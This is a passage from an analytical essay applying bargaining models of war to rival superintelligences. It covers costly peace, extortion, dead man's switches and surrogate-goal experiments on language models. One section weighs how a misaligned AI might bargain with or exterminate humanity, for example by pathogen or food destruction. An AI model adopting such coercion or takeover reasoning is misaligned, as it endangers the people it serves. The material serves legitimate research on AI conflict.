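A quick war in software would leave much less time for diplomacy. If the war used all of both sides' computing power for a week and damaged nothing, an inspection that took a tenth of their computing power for ten weeks would use just as much. Rivals that had to simulate each other in detail could easily use more than that.

Other settlement costs grow with the stake. If the rivals permanently set aside one part in 100 million of everything they own to watch each other, k is one part in 100 million however many galaxies they have. That is five times the cost of a war that uses up two billionths of the stake. In that case, a joint successor could be the better choice even if it took years to build, because it would end the need for monitoring. Two patient rivals would lose about a billionth of the reachable galaxies to a five-year delay, half as much as they would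 lose in the war.

### When armed peace costs more than war

The largest cost of settling may be staying armed. Powell noted that this cost could give rivals a reason to fight, and *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) develops the idea, under the name "costly peace", into an explanation of particular wars. The costs of peace are enough on their own to cause war if and only if they exceed the costs of war. Rivals may then fight even when they know each other's strength and neither is about to grow stronger.

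Coe argues that the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 because of the cost of maintaining the balance of power between them. Peace can also be expensive because outsiders impose sanctions, as they did on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91, or because one side keeps taking what the other produces, which gives the victim less reason to produce. Coe explains the American War of Independence this way, with Britain taking from the colonies.

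Arming can also lead to more arming. In the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), a state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy in peacetime. This makes the status quo less valuable to it and attack more tempting, so the rival needs more arms to deter it. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2025) describes two countries facing a similar choice. War destroys resources and stops trade, but it makes the winner's gains permanent and removes the need to arm later. Peace preserves trade, but the countries must keep renegotiating under the threat of war.

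In both models the rivals keep facing each other, which can make peace less attractive. *The Costs of Conflict* describes a model, which McBride and Skaperdas developed and tested in the laboratory, where rivals are more likely to fight if they may meet again. The more they have to spend on arms, the more they gain by ending the rivalry.

Whether war would waste more than armed peace depends heavily on how patient the superintelligences are. Suppose armed peace uses up 0.1% of two rivals' output forever, while a war would stop all production for ten years and leave the winner with no need for arms. After 10,000 years, the arms would have used up as much output as the war, so two rivals that planned to last for billions of years would both prefer to fight. If they discounted the future at 1% a year, they would lose 9.6% of the stake to war and only 0.1% to arms, so they would keep the peace.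 At a discount rate of about 0.01% a year, they would be indifferent between the two.

Coe points out that a war of this kind can leave both sides better off on average than peace would. People on Earth would gain nothing from the savings on arms, and the war could kill them.

The rivals would do even better if they could disarm without fighting. Coe attributes costly peace to the same secrets and broken promises that cause other wars, since rivals that could trust each other would not need arms. Two superintelligences that could verify each other's disarmament, or build a joint successor, would avoid the costs of both arms and war.

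Victory must also end the spending. Coe counts any costs of peace that continue after a war as costs of the war. A winner that had to stay on guard against its rival's hidden backups, or against a third AI, would save much less than 0.1%. Rivals in different galaxies might keep spending on their defences indefinitely, because an attacker would probably have little chance of winning and war would therefore offer no way to stop.

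## Who gains when war is made more costly?

Making war more costly widens the bargaining range, but it also changes who gets what. In Fearon's model, the two sides together save c_A + c_B by making a deal instead of fighting. If they split that saving equally, A receives its reservation value plus half of the saving:

p − c_A + (c_A + c_B)/2 = p + (c_B − c_A)/2.

A's share rises with B's cost of war and falls with A's own. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and war would cost A 5% of the stake and B 15%. A's share can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and if the two sides equally split what they save by avoiding war, A gets 0.55. B gets only 0.45, despite being just as likely to win, because it would lose more by fighting.

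Each side can therefore improve its terms by making war more damaging for the other or less damaging for itself. If A could inflict another ten percentage points of damage on B, A's share would rise by five points to 0.6. B could regain those five points by building enough backups and spare factories to cut its own losses by ten points.

Equal efforts by both sides leave A's share unchanged. If each side adds ten points to the other's cost, A still gets 0.55, but a war would waste 40% of the stake instead of 20%. If each side instead cuts its own cost by five points, A still gets 0.55, but the bargaining range shrinks to half its original width. Backups can therefore make peace more fragile if both sides have them, even though they look purely defensive.

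### A weak rival that can destroy part of the stake

Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the stake whoever wins. If the two sides settle instead and split the saving equally, A gets a share of p(1 − d) + d/2. This moves towards half as d grows, so the weaker side gets better terms when war would be more destructive.

Suppose B has only a 1% chance of winning but can ensure that war destroys a fifth of the stake. War is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 to A and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to B. B's share of a peaceful settlement can be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.208, and it gets 0.108 if the two split the saving from avoiding war equally. If war destroyed nothing and had no other costs, B would get 0.01.

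Almost all of B's leverage comes from A's cost of war. B could get at most 0.208, of which 0.198 is that cost and 0.01 reflects B's chance of winning.

*freeing thucydides*, a speculative post about peace deals negotiated by AIs, predicts that the balance of military power at the time of a deal will set its terms, and that the parties will give up their weapons permanently, which would make those terms permanent too. A side that won better terms by becoming more dangerous just before the deal would keep them forever, so both sides would have a strong reason to arm while they negotiated.

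### What could humans demand from a stronger AI?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would probably rather negotiate with humanity than fight it, and that even a very small share of resources might leave people well off. A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, replied that humans could ask for no more than the AI would lose by exterminating them.

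The critic thinks war would have a low cost for the AI, because it could spread a pathogen or destroy food supplies. People need a large share of the resources that exist today. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, they would fill about 4% of the world's land, and farming now takes up about a third of it. Humanity could try to raise the AI's costs by threatening to destroy resources, but the critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons could do enough damage to an AI that had spread too widely to be switched off.

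Fearon's model supports the critic's limit once the weaker side's chance of winning is added to it. The weaker side can get at most 1 − p + c_A, where 1 − p is that chance and c_A is the stronger side's cost of war. An AI with a one in 10,000 chance of losing would give up as much as 0.01% of the stake to avoid a war, even if fighting cost it nothing.

Both sides of this debate also need to measure everything against the same stake. For a patient AI that wanted every reachable galaxy, 0.01% of the stake would be about two million galaxies, far more than today's population could need. By Ord's figures, the AI would give up that many galaxies only to avoid a delay of at least half a million years.

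Keeping Earth is a much smaller demand, which would mainly delay a patient AI. If leaving Earth to humans slowed the AI by a month, it would prefer that to war only if humans could set it back by more than a month in the fighting, or had a tiny chance of stopping it altogether. An AI would miss Earth's resources most during its early growth, as the critic rightly says, but a war would also delay it most then.

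*Agenda*, a post about trading with partly misaligned AIs, imagines an AI that would almost certainly win a war against humans but offers them 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. A risk-neutral AI would make that offer only if its chance of losing and its cost of fighting added up to at least 0.1%. Because humans would get so little, the post treats such a deal as a way to salvage something after a catastrophic failure of alignment.

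### Would a loser carry out its threat?

An agent that cares only about resources gains nothing by destroying them. If it is certain to lose a war, it also loses nothing by destroying them, because it will end up with no resources either way. If B is in this position, it might destroy a fifth of the stake or leave it intact, and A couldn't predict which.

If A could guarantee B a thousandth of the stake for leaving everything intact, B would do better to accept than to carry out its threat. A can foresee this, so it has little reason to offer B 10.8% beforehand.

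B can make the threat believable by committing to it before the crisis. It might build a system that automatically destroys its factories if it loses control of them, and let A inspect the system. The critic of Barnett suggests a similar device, a dead man's switch that would destroy resources if an AI broke its agreement with humanity.

Such a system could go off by accident. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a false alarm will destroy a fifth of everything both sides hold. The expected loss is 0.2% of the stake. B holds 10.8% of the stake, so it bears a loss of only about 0.02% of the stake, far less than it gains by raising its share from 1% to 10.8%. A bears the rest, and neither side counts the harm to bystanders.

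A might also attack before B finishes the system. Once it works, A can expect only 89.2% of the stake instead of 99%, so A would rather attack early than wait if doing so would cost it less than 9.8% of the stake. B could avoid this by building the system in secret, but it would give B no leverage until A knew about it.

### Arming and extortion

If two sides split the saving from peace equally, a side that raises its rival's cost of war by 1% of the stake gains 0.5% of the stake in the settlement. If A can raise B's cost by 5% of the stake by spending 2% of the stake on weapons, it gains 2.5%, or 0.5% after paying for the weapons. If B does the same, the gains cancel and each side has lost 2%.

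The power to destroy is also useful to agents that have no claim to the stake. A third AI that could never win a war, but could destroy 1% of what A owns, could demand up to that 1% for not attacking. Ten such AIs could together demand up to 10%, and each payment would encourage others to acquire the same power.

A could commit never to give in to extortion. That would deter any extortionist that learned of the commitment in time, but one that had already committed to its threat would carry it out, and A would lose the resources.

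### Rarer wars and worse wars

When the rivals have secrets, higher costs can make war less frequent and still increase the average loss. In Fearon's single-demand model, again with a $100 prize and even odds, suppose A thinks B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. The table shows what happens as A's own cost rises.

| A's cost of war | Chance of war | Combined expected loss | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
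|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 50% | $5.00 | $60.00 | $35.00 |
| $10 | 37.5% | $6.56 | $55.63 | $37.81 |
| $20 | 25% | $6.25 | $52.50 | $41.25 |
| $30 | 12.5% | $4.06 | $50.63 | $45.31 |
| $40 | 0% | $0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

As A's cost of war rises from zero, A demands less and B accepts more often. But A also loses more in each war that still happens, and at first this outweighs the benefit of fewer wars. The combined expected loss peaks at $6.67, when A's cost is a third of the highest cost B might have. It then falls but stays above its starting level of $5 until A's cost reaches about $26.67.

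The chance of war falls to zero only when A's cost reaches $40. The proof of Fearon's Claim 2 gives the general threshold as 1/h(0), where h(0) is the probability density that A assigns to B having a cost of zero. In the example, h(0) is 1/40 per dollar. If A thinks B is more likely to have almost no cost of fighting, A stops making risky demands at a lower cost of its own.

B gains and A loses throughout the table. B therefore has a reason to make war more costly for A, even where this raises their combined expected loss, as it does from the first row to the second. A has a reason to resist, even where the higher cost would prevent wars.

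Bystanders' interests may differ from those of both sides. If every war does them the same harm, they benefit whenever war becomes less likely. If the harm is proportional to A's cost, they are worst off when that cost is $20. Their expected harm is a third higher at $20 than at $10, even though war is less likely.

The threshold is sharper when the doubt is about strength. In the earlier example, A was 90% sure that B was strong, and A's chance of winning was one percentage point higher if B was weak. War breaks out 90% of the time if the combined costs are below about 0.11% of the stake, and never if they are above it. Doubling the costs from 0.05% to 0.1% would double the expected loss without preventing any wars, but raising them to 0.12% would prevent them all.

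B takes a risk by aiming past the threshold, because where the threshold lies depends on how sure A is of B's strength. If B misjudges A's certainty, it may pay for more destructive weapons and make the coming war worse.

### Surrogate goals

A threat could influence a rival without doing real damage if the rival cared about something harmless, called a surrogate goal, as much as it cared about the damage. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Safe Pareto improvements generalise the idea.

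Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes Alice, who faces death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives. She may still pay, so a surrogate goal does not prevent extortion.

In the case of the weak rival, A could adopt a surrogate goal by coming to dislike some harmless act by B as much as losing a fifth of the stake. B could then threaten that act instead of the destruction and still obtain 10.8%. If talks failed and B carried out its threat, the stake would survive. A surrogate goal cannot make a war of conquest harmless in the same way, because a side that fights to take resources needs the real resources.

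Baumann argues that Alice should respond to the new threats much as she did to the old ones. If the new threats worked less well, Bob might punish her for making the change by targeting her original goals. If they worked better, she would attract more extortion. Keeping the two kinds of threat equally attractive is difficult, since a new mining technique could suddenly make the sphere much cheaper to produce.

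A single sphere also limits the size of the threat. If Bob wanted to put more pressure on Alice, he might threaten her life as well. Baumann suggests Alice should dislike larger spheres more, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger one.

Private information makes this harder. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the threatener may be the only one who knows which threat it can carry out more easily. To be safe, Alice could make the sphere a more tempting target, but she would then lose more to extortion.

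Alice also has to convince Bob that she cares about the sphere. People usually judge what others value by their actions, and Alice does not want to spend her life preventing platinum spheres. If she ignores them until someone threatens her, Bob has little reason to believe she minds them. Two superintelligences that could inspect each other's code might avoid this problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent would not want to keep such a goal. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to protect it from threats as she had to protect her life, so she may replace it with another surrogate. She may also want to delete the goal. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping it. She could also follow a decision theory that chooses a whole policy in advance, and treat threats against the sphere as serious because that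 policy serves her original goals.

Widespread use could weaken the effect. If everyone knows that carrying out a threat does no real harm, threateners may take more risks and their targets may be more tempted to refuse. The agents have to keep treating a harmless conflict as a serious one, even though their original goals no longer give them a direct reason to.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the idea on language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

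Simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better, in which a model checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, translated any such threat into the corresponding harmful one, and responded to the translation in a new conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. The new conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Training GPT-3.5 on examples of the right responses worked about as well, but had more side effects when money was at risk of burning for other reasons, such as a fire.

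Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers had to correct this before they could run the test.

The experiments tested only how the target responds, so they do not show that a threatener would choose the harmless threat. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real target might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, and that the equivalent response to burned money is unclear. Superintelligences would have many more ways to respond to a threat, and each response would need a harmless equivalent that their rivals also accepted.
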